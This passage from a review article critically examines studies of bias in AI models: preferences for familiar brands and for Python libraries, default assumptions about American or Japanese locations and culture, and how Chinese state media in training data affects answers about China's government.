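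The paper's discussion reports ratios close to or above 7 to 1 in all comparisons for GPT-4o and Gemini, but in its tables only 17 of those 32 comparisons are above 7 to 1, and six are below 3 to 1. The largest ratios are also unreliable. Europe has few laptop makers, so some kinds of user probably got no European recommendations, and the added 0.5 then largely determines the ratio.

The laptop result also shows why equal mentions are a poor reference distribution. Rienecker and colleagues therefore checked some topics against outside figures, but several of these don't fit the questions either:

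- The top ten running-shoe brands by sales, they report, comprise four American, three European and three Asian companies. Their source ranks footwear companies by revenue, so it isn't specific to running shoes, and a count of companies gives the tenth-largest as much weight as the largest.
- Nine of GPT-4o's ten most recommended getaway cities were American, as were all ten of Gemini's, whereas the ten cities with the most international visitors are all in Asia or Europe. But most people spend a weekend away fairly near home.
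- The world's best-selling maker of electric cars is BYD, a Chinese company. It did not sell passenger cars in the United States at the time, so global sales are the wrong reference for an American buyer.

The university comparison is better because rankings are at least meant to measure quality. The top ten in the QS World University Rankings included five European universities, four American and one Asian, while the models recommended mostly American ones.

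The larger problem is that the questions did not give a location. Verizon is a sensible phone company to suggest to somebody in Ohio but useless to somebody in Stockholm. A fair baseline would depend on where people who ask such questions in English live and what they can buy there. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and "weekend getaway" is a rather American phrase. The results are good evidence that the models answered by default as if the user were American, but weaker evidence that they treated foreign companies unfairly. Rienecker and colleagues think the cause is mostly the amount of American, English-language material in training data, but they did not measure exposure.

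### Identical products under different names

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, avoided having to choose an outside reference by making the products identical except for their names. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, in English and in Chinese. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the models did not recognise. All ten had the same ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas random choice would have selected it about 67 times. They also chose the real brand in all 213 trials with USB cables and batteries.

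The researchers then paired one real brand with one invented brand and varied the invented brand's advantage in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. With no advantage, the invented brand won 4 to 6 per cent of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, it won 64 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the type of advantage. The researchers estimate that it would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 per cent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. They did not test 0.075 stars directly, but calculated it by drawing a straight line between the results for no advantage and for 0.1 stars.

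It is also an average over models that behaved very differently.

| How often the invented brand won | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher rating | 92% | 83% | 22% |
| Equal features, plus a made-up clinical trial | 69% | 99% | 55% |
| Equal features, plus a string of grander made-up claims | 92.5% | 100% | 8.8% |

The rate at which Claude chose the invented brand levelled off at about 42.5 per cent, however large the brand's rating advantage. The 0.075-star threshold therefore does not apply to Claude.

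In another 14,395 trials, in which models ranked ten products of high, medium or low quality, brand explained 1.2 per cent of the variation in rank. Price, rating and reviews together explained 82.4 per cent, and position in the list 6.5 per cent. These shares depend on the products the researchers chose. Excellent products came first and poor ones last or nearly last whatever their names, which left little variation for brand to explain. Among medium products, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented ones 5.6. The medium case is more realistic for a shopper comparing ten decent moisturisers.

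Chu and Hou interpret the brand name as a tiebreaker, which a model uses when it has no other basis for choosing. But every rival brand in their lists was invented, so the models may have been favouring famous names or merely avoiding names they had never seen. Chu and Hou think avoidance is unlikely because a small advantage was enough to overcome it, but that argument is weak for Claude.

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested the two explanations separately on newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Perplexity's Sonar. For each of 24 shopping questions, a model ranked five real product pages from brands on the Italian market. The researchers changed the names on one page and left its other wording alone. The page's average rank was 3.21 under its true name and 3.65 under an invented one, a loss of 0.44 places. This effect is much smaller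 than in Chu and Hou's lists, presumably because the five pages described different products and gave the models other reasons to choose.

In tests by Monaco and colleagues, putting a lesser-known real brand on the page instead of an invented name raised the ranking by 0.19 places. Using a better-known brand raised it by only a further 0.05 places, which could be chance. This suggests that models rank names they do not recognise lower, but favour well-known brands only slightly over lesser-known ones. However, the models could identify the original brand from the text alone in up to 38 per cent of attempts, so changing the names did not always hide it.

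### Does web search help?

An assistant that searches the web could find good products that rarely appear in its model's training data. Monaco and colleagues tested this with 80 shopping questions in Italian on sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity, half of them with web search, and measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians search for its name on Google.

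Letting the chatbots search the web made no measurable difference to how much they favoured popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it. With web search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the assistant. GPT-5.5 used web search for 98 per cent of the answers where it was available, but Gemini used it for only 44 per cent, so the Gemini comparison is partly between two sets of answers produced without search.

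Part of the reason may be that a model writes its own search queries. For travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search named 45 per cent of the most popular brands that it later mentioned, but only 7 per cent of the least popular ones. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 158,099 answers to commercial questions, also finds that ChatGPT's searches include brands it learned about in training, and that it favours websites it learned about in the same way. However, popular brands would appear on more web pages regardless of the model's training, and nearly all the brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared on at least one page that its search returned.

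These assistants clearly favour popular brands compared with an equal split of mentions, but they may under-represent them compared with Google searches. If the top fifth of brands received 80 per cent of all searches, for example, an assistant that matched those shares would mention them four times as often as the average brand, which is more than any of the three assistants did. The study also left out brands that no assistant mentioned at least five times, which have the strongest grounds for complaint.

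Retrieval can even put a known brand at a disadvantage. In a small test by Chu and Hou, software passed the model only the five product descriptions whose wording best matched the request. The real brand's description matched poorly, so it reached the model only rarely, and only when a rival used made-up clinical claims. Commercial search systems are much more elaborate, so the test shows only that the effect of retrieval depends on how a company builds it.

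### The best-known brand and the recommended one

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models often don't recommend the brand they name first, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't determine recommendations. He asked 102 current models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In separate chats, he asked them to recommend one and then to say which they would pick. In 26 categories, the most common pick was different from the brand named most often. For example, the models most often named Nike, Chrome and Google, but picked Brooks, Firefox and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

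This is compatible with Monaco and colleagues' results, because they counted every brand in an answer. In Parikh's test, the brand a model named first was on its list of recommendations 83 per cent of the time, but was its final pick only 31 per cent of the time. When that brand was on the list, the model picked it 37 per cent of the time, not much more than the 30 per cent expected from a random draw. Fame seems to get a brand onto the list but to make little difference to the final choice. When the models picked a different brand, they mostly agreed on which one, so the final choices were still concentrated on a few brands.

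Parikh traced the change through three open model families that publish a version from each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked the eventual picks with recommendations. One pretrained model completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, but completed a sentence recommending a good browser with Firefox in 13 of 20. Supervised fine-tuning changed little. Preference optimisation then raised the probability of the eventual pick over the best-known brand by 11 to 24 percentage points.

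Yet the preference data hardly mentioned these brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs of answers, Parikh found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that responded to a request for advice by naming the brand the model ended up choosing. He suspects that the preferences come from the other AI models that judged which answers were better. In the one model family with a single judge, GPT-4o, training moved choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This explanation is tentative because all three families come from one laboratory and one model's sampled answers changed at a later stage. If it is right, a developer could not remove the preference by rebalancing brand names in the preference data, because the data contain almost none.

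Giving an assistant web search might not change these picks either, because the assistant may not use it. Claude Opus 5.5 had search available but answered Parikh's question in all 42 categories without searching.

### Telling a model to ignore the name

A simpler remedy would be to instruct the model not to favour any name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this in a study of how 12 models choose between news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They gave the models three articles about each of 3,855 news events and asked them to choose one to publish. Showing the outlets' names strongly affected the choices. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, many choices switched to the article that now had the preferred outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened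 the preference.

Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. When choosing between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest one 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to focus on price. Most Amazon sellers are unfamiliar, however, so this does not show that the same instruction would overcome a preference for a famous brand.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether exposure explains the preferences. In ten large collections of training text, they counted how often each news outlet's name occurred near the phrase "journalistic standards", the quality on which the models had compared the outlets. The counts did not predict the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. Such counts do not distinguish praise of an outlet's standards from criticism of them. The collections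 may also differ from the data that trained these models. Still, the result is a reason not to use word counts as a measure of reputation.

*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) finds that models link negative descriptions with local brands more than with global ones. In seven of eight tests, the pattern remained when the researchers replaced every brand name with "global brand" or "local brand". The number of times a particular brand appeared in training cannot explain that result, but the way people write about local brands in general might.

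### Programming languages and libraries

Programmers now leave many technical choices to AI, including which libraries (packages of ready-made code) to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks that did not specify a library. All eight relied most on the same three libraries. In up to 45 per cent of the tasks for which models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it. The prompt required an external library, which may have encouraged models to use unnecessary ones, though other wordings gave similar results.

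The models also favoured older libraries over newer ones. They used pandas, a library for handling tables that dates from 2010, in 58 per cent of tasks. They never used Polars, a 2020 alternative that is gaining user endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast as pandas. This comparison shows a preference for the familiar but doesn't show that the preference did any harm, because a faster-growing library is not necessarily better for a given task.

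The evidence on programming languages is stronger, because the researchers chose five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading system that must respond very quickly. They tested eight models on each project, and Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 cases (58 per cent). No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When the researchers asked for a ranking of suitable languages instead of code, the models rarely ranked Python high, and their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

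Twist and colleagues did not count the code in the models' training data. They note that an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages, and suspect that developers select extra Python for pretraining or reward it in post-training. Favoring Python and popular libraries has advantages, since the libraries are well maintained and more people can read Python.

These models are old, and today's coding agents often work in existing projects where the libraries have already been chosen. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents imported libraries in 29.5 per cent of the changes they proposed to real projects, but added a new library to the project in only 1.3 per cent. A preference for familiar tools therefore matters most when someone asks an agent to start a new project.

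### Is a familiar name a fair tiebreaker?

Rienecker and colleagues worry that chatbots' stable brand preferences will concentrate markets and hide good alternatives, especially once AI agents make purchases themselves. Sales from recommendations could also lead to more text about the same brands, which would reinforce the preference in later models. Monaco and colleagues add that a model has no information about companies founded after it was trained, however good their products are.

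The main counterargument is that a familiar name is useful information. Sellers can buy fake reviews, and an established company has a reputation to lose. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that well-known brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, so many users may want them. When two listings are otherwise identical, the shopper loses nothing by choosing the known brand.

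That reply is convincing for one shopper but less so for a whole market. Suppose half of all shoppers recognise CeraVe and choose it, while the rest pick at random from ten identical creams, including CeraVe. CeraVe gets 55 per cent of the sales, and the other nine brands get 5 per cent each. If everyone follows the recommendations of the models in Chu and Hou's test, CeraVe gets every sale. Near-ties between products are also common in some markets. Chu and Hou chose skincare partly because competing products have nearly the same active ingredients.

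Removing the preference for known brands could make models easier to mislead. Claude favored known brands the most and also most often resisted the grandest invented claims, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were nearly always swayed by them. Three models are too few to establish a connection, but a model that gives no weight to reputation has to rely on what sellers write about themselves. That would also hurt honest sellers. When some of the invented brands in a list of ten cited a made-up clinical trial, the others were never recommended in 1,414 tests.

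The tiebreaker defence also applies only when the model already has a set of candidates to choose from. Most people ask an open question, so the model has to recall a small company before it can compare it with others. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models recall little-known facts less reliably than famous ones. More specific questions seem to help a little. When Monaco and colleagues added a few sentences about a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the advantage of a brand with ten times as many Google searches fell from 0.98 to 0.80 extra mentions per 100 answers.

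## Which countries models choose when none is named

When ChoiceEval's shopping questions gave no location, the chatbots mostly recommended American names. Questions about culture produce a different default. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked models about customs, food and politics and told them to pick any place. The models usually picked a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise, they most often picked Japan.

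### The CROQ questions

The researchers listed 66 subtopics of culture, such as etiquette, dance and labour. GPT-5.1 wrote 20 questions on each, or 1,320 in all, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental mentions of a place. With translations into 23 other languages, the collection, called CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 31,680 questions. For example, the researchers ask a model what traditional dances exist "in region/place", and instruct it in the prompt to be brief and choose the place itself.

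Eight models from eight companies answered every question. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of these lists, all for answers in English, Spanish, Catalan or Basque, and found 98 per cent correct. The accuracy in the other 20 languages is unknown.

The study's measure of diversity is the number of different places a model names. This does not show whether the model names them equally often, so the researchers also calculated normalised entropy. The usual formula is

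−Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *N*

where *p* is each place's share of the mentions and *N* is the number of places. The result is 1 if all places have equal shares and close to 0 if one place has nearly all the mentions. For four countries with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, it is 0.68.

In the table, "own" is a model's average number of references per question to countries where the question's language is official. The counts for Japan and the United States exclude these references. Diversity and entropy are averages over the 24 languages.

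| Model | Own | Japan | United States | Diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 82 | 0.40 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 79 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 116 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 102 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 95 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 113 | 0.50 |
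| Command-R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 120 | 0.59 |

Five models named Japan more often than the United States, two named the United States more often, and Gemini named them equally often. Together the models named Japan 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times. They named India and China fewer than 4,000 times each.

This way of counting favours Japan because, in answers to English questions, it includes references to Japan but leaves out references to the United States, which is an "own" country for English. Without the English and Japanese questions, Japan's lead over the United States shrinks to 10,368 references against 8,782. Japan was ahead in 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese and behind in 11.

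The preference is clearest in English, where the models named Japan for about 27 per cent of the questions and the United States for 19 per cent. Japan has about 1.5 per cent of the world's population. The ranking varied by topic, with the United States first for geography and the economy, and Japan third or fourth for politics and history. With fewer questions about arts, food and manners, the models would probably have named Japan less often.

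The amount of text in a country's language does not explain Japan's position. In Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, 5.2 per cent of the text is in Japanese, 6.0 per cent in German and 6.1 per cent in Russian. Yet in languages other than their own, Germany had only 2,122 references and Russia 755. The amount of text seems to matter more for how many countries a model names. Across the 24 languages, the diversity of countries named had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl. But languages with a lot of web text also tend to be spoken by more people in more countries, which could by itself widen the range of answers.

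### Where in training the skew appears

To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to Olmo models from several stages of training. The table shows the number of references per 100 usable answers after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and in the finished model.

| Model | Japan | United States | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |
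| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |

The shares changed most during supervised fine-tuning in every case. Japan's share rose in all four models, though the United States gained far more in the smaller OLMo-2. Later training did not restore the balance of the pretrained models.

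The researchers also compared the pretrained and finished versions of eight other models, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. On average, references to Japan rose from 14 to 26 per 100 usable answers, while references to the United States changed little, from 28 to 26. Entropy fell in seven of the eight models.

Normalized entropy can exaggerate the narrowing because fine-tuned models also named more places. Each rarely named country increases *N*, which can lower the normalized entropy even if the leading countries' shares barely change. If the researchers used the usual formula, the finished OLMo-2 32B had slightly higher entropy than the pretrained version before division by ln *N*. The rise in Japan's share does not depend on this formula.

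A larger weakness is that the pretrained models were given a different prompt from the finished ones. Because pretrained models only continue text, the researchers showed them example questions and answers, two of which named countries, and discarded any answer that repeated one of those countries. For the pretrained Olmo 3, 608 of the 1,320 answers were unusable. The researchers also gave this prompt to three finished Olmo models, which still tended to favour the United States and Japan, so the prompt is unlikely to have caused the whole difference.

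The table also contains fewer independent tests than it appears to, because both Olmo 3 models come from the same pretrained model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the Instruct version's fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think version.

### Why pretraining counts are not enough

How often a model names a country depends on more than how often similar passages in its pretraining data name it. The pretrained Olmo 3 named the United States about five times as often as Japan. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model named Japan about twice as often as the United States.

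Post-training that only sharpened existing probabilities would not easily explain this reversal either, because it would widen existing leads. Sharpening could still put Japan ahead overall if Japan had led narrowly on many questions and the United States had led widely on a few, but the study did not measure probabilities for individual questions.

The example answers used in fine-tuning are a more likely cause. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B belongs to the Qwen family, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the CROQ test both strongly favoured Japan, so Olmo 3 may have inherited this preference. The Instruct version then trained on examples from more sources, including GPT-4.1, but its references to Japan fell only from 37 to 32 per 100 answers.

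Karouzos and colleagues also found evidence that the examples matter. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, though they did not count the countries named. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think version had 62 per cent less variety than the pretrained model, and the Instruct version had 38 per cent less. Versions trained directly with reinforcement learning, without the example answers, kept 93 per cent of the variety on average.

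Relatively few examples may determine how a model answers cultural questions. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used software to label 1.5 million prompts from the Instruct version's fine-tuning data. It classified 12 per cent as cultural, compared with 65 per cent for CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages. The labels are rough, since the software often disagreed with human reviewers about English texts. The researchers also did not label the answers, where a country might first appear.

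Fine-tuning may also change which part of the pretraining data a model draws on. English-language guides to foreign customs may discuss Japan unusually often, and an assistant's explanation resembles such a guide more than a list of quiz answers does. Pretraining counts would then still matter, but only those from that kind of text. Parikh's results for browsers fit this idea, because pretraining had already linked Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with fame. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to even out the countries in the fine-tuning examples, retrain the model and ask the questions again. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not try this.

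### Questions with a different answer in each country

A model that assumes a question about dance refers to Japan does little harm, but one that gives the wrong country's emergency number could do more. In the Google Research study *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions about topics such as phone codes, tax years and the drinking age. They asked each question in 12 languages without naming a country, and collected the correct answers for 49 places.

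The study's measure of bias towards the United States is the share of responses that give the American answer, minus the share expected because that answer is also correct locally. In Indonesia, for example, the drinking age is 21, as in the United States. Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer was correct locally about 26 per cent of the time, but models gave it in 50 per cent of their responses, so the average bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

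Most of these responses were at least partly correct. In 17.5 per cent of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer but added the American one, such as by listing phone codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 8.7 per cent, it chose an answer that was valid in the United States and some of the countries that share the language. In another 6.5 per cent, it gave only the American answer. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date for the US Constitution.

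Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared pretrained and fine-tuned models, this time with the same prompt for both. The fine-tuned models had a higher American bias in every family. They also listed more answers per question, and the more this number increased, the more the bias increased (a correlation of 0.95). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made them more likely to give several options, usually including the American one. In CROQ, by contrast, the prompt asked for a single place.

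Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with more speakers. Spain and Mexico were over-represented among Spanish-speaking countries, while Honduras and Bolivia were under-represented. This comparison gives each country equal weight, apart from adjustments for shared answers. On a scale where 1 means no bias, a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. Population is a better reference for guessing where a user lives, and by that standard the models give small countries too much weight.

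Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that how often models assume American rules depends heavily on whether they have to choose one country. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, 60 questions about law and public services in English and Chinese. With no added instructions, the four American models assumed American rules in 29 per cent of their English answers, and most of the others compared countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, they assumed American rules 70 per cent of the time, and the three Chinese models did so 81 per cent of the time. In Chinese, all seven models assumed Chinese rules far more often than American ones.

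The American default is weaker in Wang and Suresh's study than in Google's test, partly because Wang and Suresh counted only the main country in each answer, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any American answer. CROQ and other studies that force a choice probably also overstate how often a user would get an answer about only one country.

### How ChatGPT ranks places

Researchers have also tested how models judge places that the question names. Manvi and colleagues found in 2024 that models rated people in richer areas as more likeable, attractive and intelligent, according to *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026). The three researchers extended this work by putting 20.3 million comparisons to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025.

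The researchers compared 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods, on up to 311 qualities, such as safety, bread and intelligence. For each quality, they asked the model to choose between every pair of places twice, once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other place both times, and otherwise scored zero. Around 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or refusal, most often for insulting qualities such as stupidity.

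When asked where people are smarter, the model ranked all high-income countries near the top and most African countries near the bottom, with Chad last. It ranked France first for art and bread. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to rank people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful.

Other rankings do not follow wealth. Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. Kerche and colleagues suggest that a few strong associations, such as Persian poets, can outweigh a shortage of other text about a country. North Korea came last for vibes despite plenty of news about it, presumably because much of that news is about famine and repression.

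The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) announced these results, but the study did not measure amplification, because the researchers did not compare the rankings with a reference such as the training data or income statistics. They describe their explanations as interpretations. There may also be no consistent order behind the rankings. Although GPT-4o-mini repeated its choices 97 per cent of the time in a test, the models tested sometimes chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

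A better reference distribution would not solve the problem for a question such as which country has smarter people. The best answer may be a refusal, which the forced choice made less likely. The effects on restaurants and other businesses are more concrete. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked three models for recommendations in 304 American neighbourhoods and found that the models recommended some restaurants that did not exist and consistently omitted real ones.

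### Does naming the country help?

The simplest remedy is to name the country in the prompt. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their factual questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico". They report the result mainly as a correlation, which makes the benefit hard to judge. Among models that answered more than 70 per cent of the labelled questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). The more accurate models could still wrongly give the American answer less often overall. For example, a model that gives the American answer in 40 per cent of its 10 errors does so four times, compared with six times for a model that gives it in 20 per cent of its 30 errors.

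Naming a country cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on everyday life in named countries. When the models were wrong, they tended to give answers from neighbouring or better-documented countries.

The evidence on values is mixed. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), three models answered a survey question on a scale from 1 to 10 as 63 different people. One model mostly answered 7, whatever the person's country. Even a country that models often choose may be poorly portrayed. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three recent models treated Japan as more group-oriented than its own survey answers suggest, which the paper attributes to old stereotypes in training text.

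Fine-tuning a model on survey answers from many countries can make its predictions more accurate but less varied. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of survey respondents in 12 countries, including their nationality, and asked them to predict the respondents' answers. The spread of a pretrained Llama model's predictions was 1.22 times that of the real answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut this to 0.59 and barely improved accuracy. Ziaei then trained a later version on real survey answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but the spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50 overall, and to only 0.11 for Nigeria, where the model gave nearly the same answer for every respondent.

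Sampling at a temperature of 1 barely changed the spread. Mixing in predictions from a model without the survey training raised it from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of questions, but Nigeria still reached only 0.36. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also finds that cultural fine-tuning brings answers closer to each group's but makes the answers less varied. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that training on preferences from particular countries moves models in the right direction but leaves the countries too similar to one another.

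None of these methods changes what happens when the user names no country. Telling a model to vary its choices is unlikely to work well. Jang and colleagues found that models follow stated probabilities poorly, and a model in a new chat has no record of the countries it chose in earlier ones. Software could instead draw a country from a chosen distribution and insert it into the prompt, much as Nizam and Davis do for people in images. This approach would suit requests for a story or an example of a custom.

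It would be useless for a question about taxes, where the user needs one country's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant ask for the location or state at the start which country its answer covers. They did not test either approach, and they warn that frequent questions could burden people who are new to a country and unfamiliar with its institutions.

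## State media in training data and answers about governments

Wang and Suresh found that chatbots usually assume Chinese rules when a question is in Chinese. The language of a question can also change how favourably a model describes a government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens partly because governments that control the press also shape the text available for training. Their evidence is six studies, five about China and one covering 37 countries. They accept that each study alone has other possible explanations.

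### Government scripts in web text

China's central government sends some articles to newspapers with orders to print them. Members of the team had already identified about 530,000 such scripted articles from 2012 to 2022. For the first study, they added 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which contains 189 million web documents.

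Researchers compared documents by their five-word sequences, scoring each pair from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample and judged that in 86 and 95 per cent of the pairs just above this threshold, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

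When Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese Wikipedia's wording in the same way as they had for state material, 0.13 per cent of documents matched. The documents that matched state material outnumber these by about 12 to 1. The researchers also give a ratio of about 41 to 1, but this exaggerates the difference because they identified the Wikipedia pages by web address, which leaves out copies on other sites.

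These figures measure exposure, not whether a page supports the government. A critic's page would also match if it quoted a long official statement. But the two sources cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes, so the total amount of state-influenced text is probably larger.

### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could complete phrases from state media. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases typical of the state material and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, each 20 words long. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the output with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing less than 40 per cent of the characters.

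The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. In a sample of web text, the state phrases had more possible endings than the others, which suggests that the result is not due to official slogans being easy to guess.

The researchers also tested three-sentence passages from 6,499 widely reprinted articles, and at least one model completed 37 different passages. Four of the five models could complete a report of Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an aircraft fire in Moscow. Such messages follow a formula, so a model might reconstruct some of the wording without having seen that report. Together, the tests are good evidence that the companies trained their models on state media, but they do not show how much the companies used or whether it affected answers about politics.

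### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested cause and effect by giving a model more state media and measuring how its answers changed. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same group of state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
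- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, with the state material removed

The researchers trained each version of the model on up to 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. To reduce the computing power needed, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English.

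The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of the base model, which had the same fine-tuning but no added Chinese text, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each model's answers about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave answers that were judged more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news also made answers more favourable, but by less, and general web text had the smallest effect. The table shows how the models answered one question after training on all 64,000 examples.

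| Added text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| General web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads it |

Scripted articles had a larger effect than an equal number of unscripted news articles on similar subjects. This suggests that what the articles said, or how they said it, mattered as well as how many there were.

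However, the topics used for matching were as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted articles may still have mentioned political leaders more often. They were probably also more repetitive, because many newspapers print the same script. The 6,499 widely reprinted articles used in the memorisation test came from this scripted set and formed only 1,788 groups of related texts. Models learn repeated text more thoroughly, so repetition may explain part of the difference, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the favourable message.

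The 80 per cent figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer separately, the scripted news again had the largest effect.

The effect is probably smaller in commercial training than in this experiment. The scripts were the last Chinese text the model was trained on, and later examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. The scripts also made up all of the added text, whereas state material is a small part of a normal web collection. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. It also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and do not use it to estimate the effect in commercial models.

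### Asking in Chinese and in English

Training on the scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in languages such as Spanish. If state media has influenced commercial models in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

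To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language the question had been asked in. On average, 75.3 per cent of them chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

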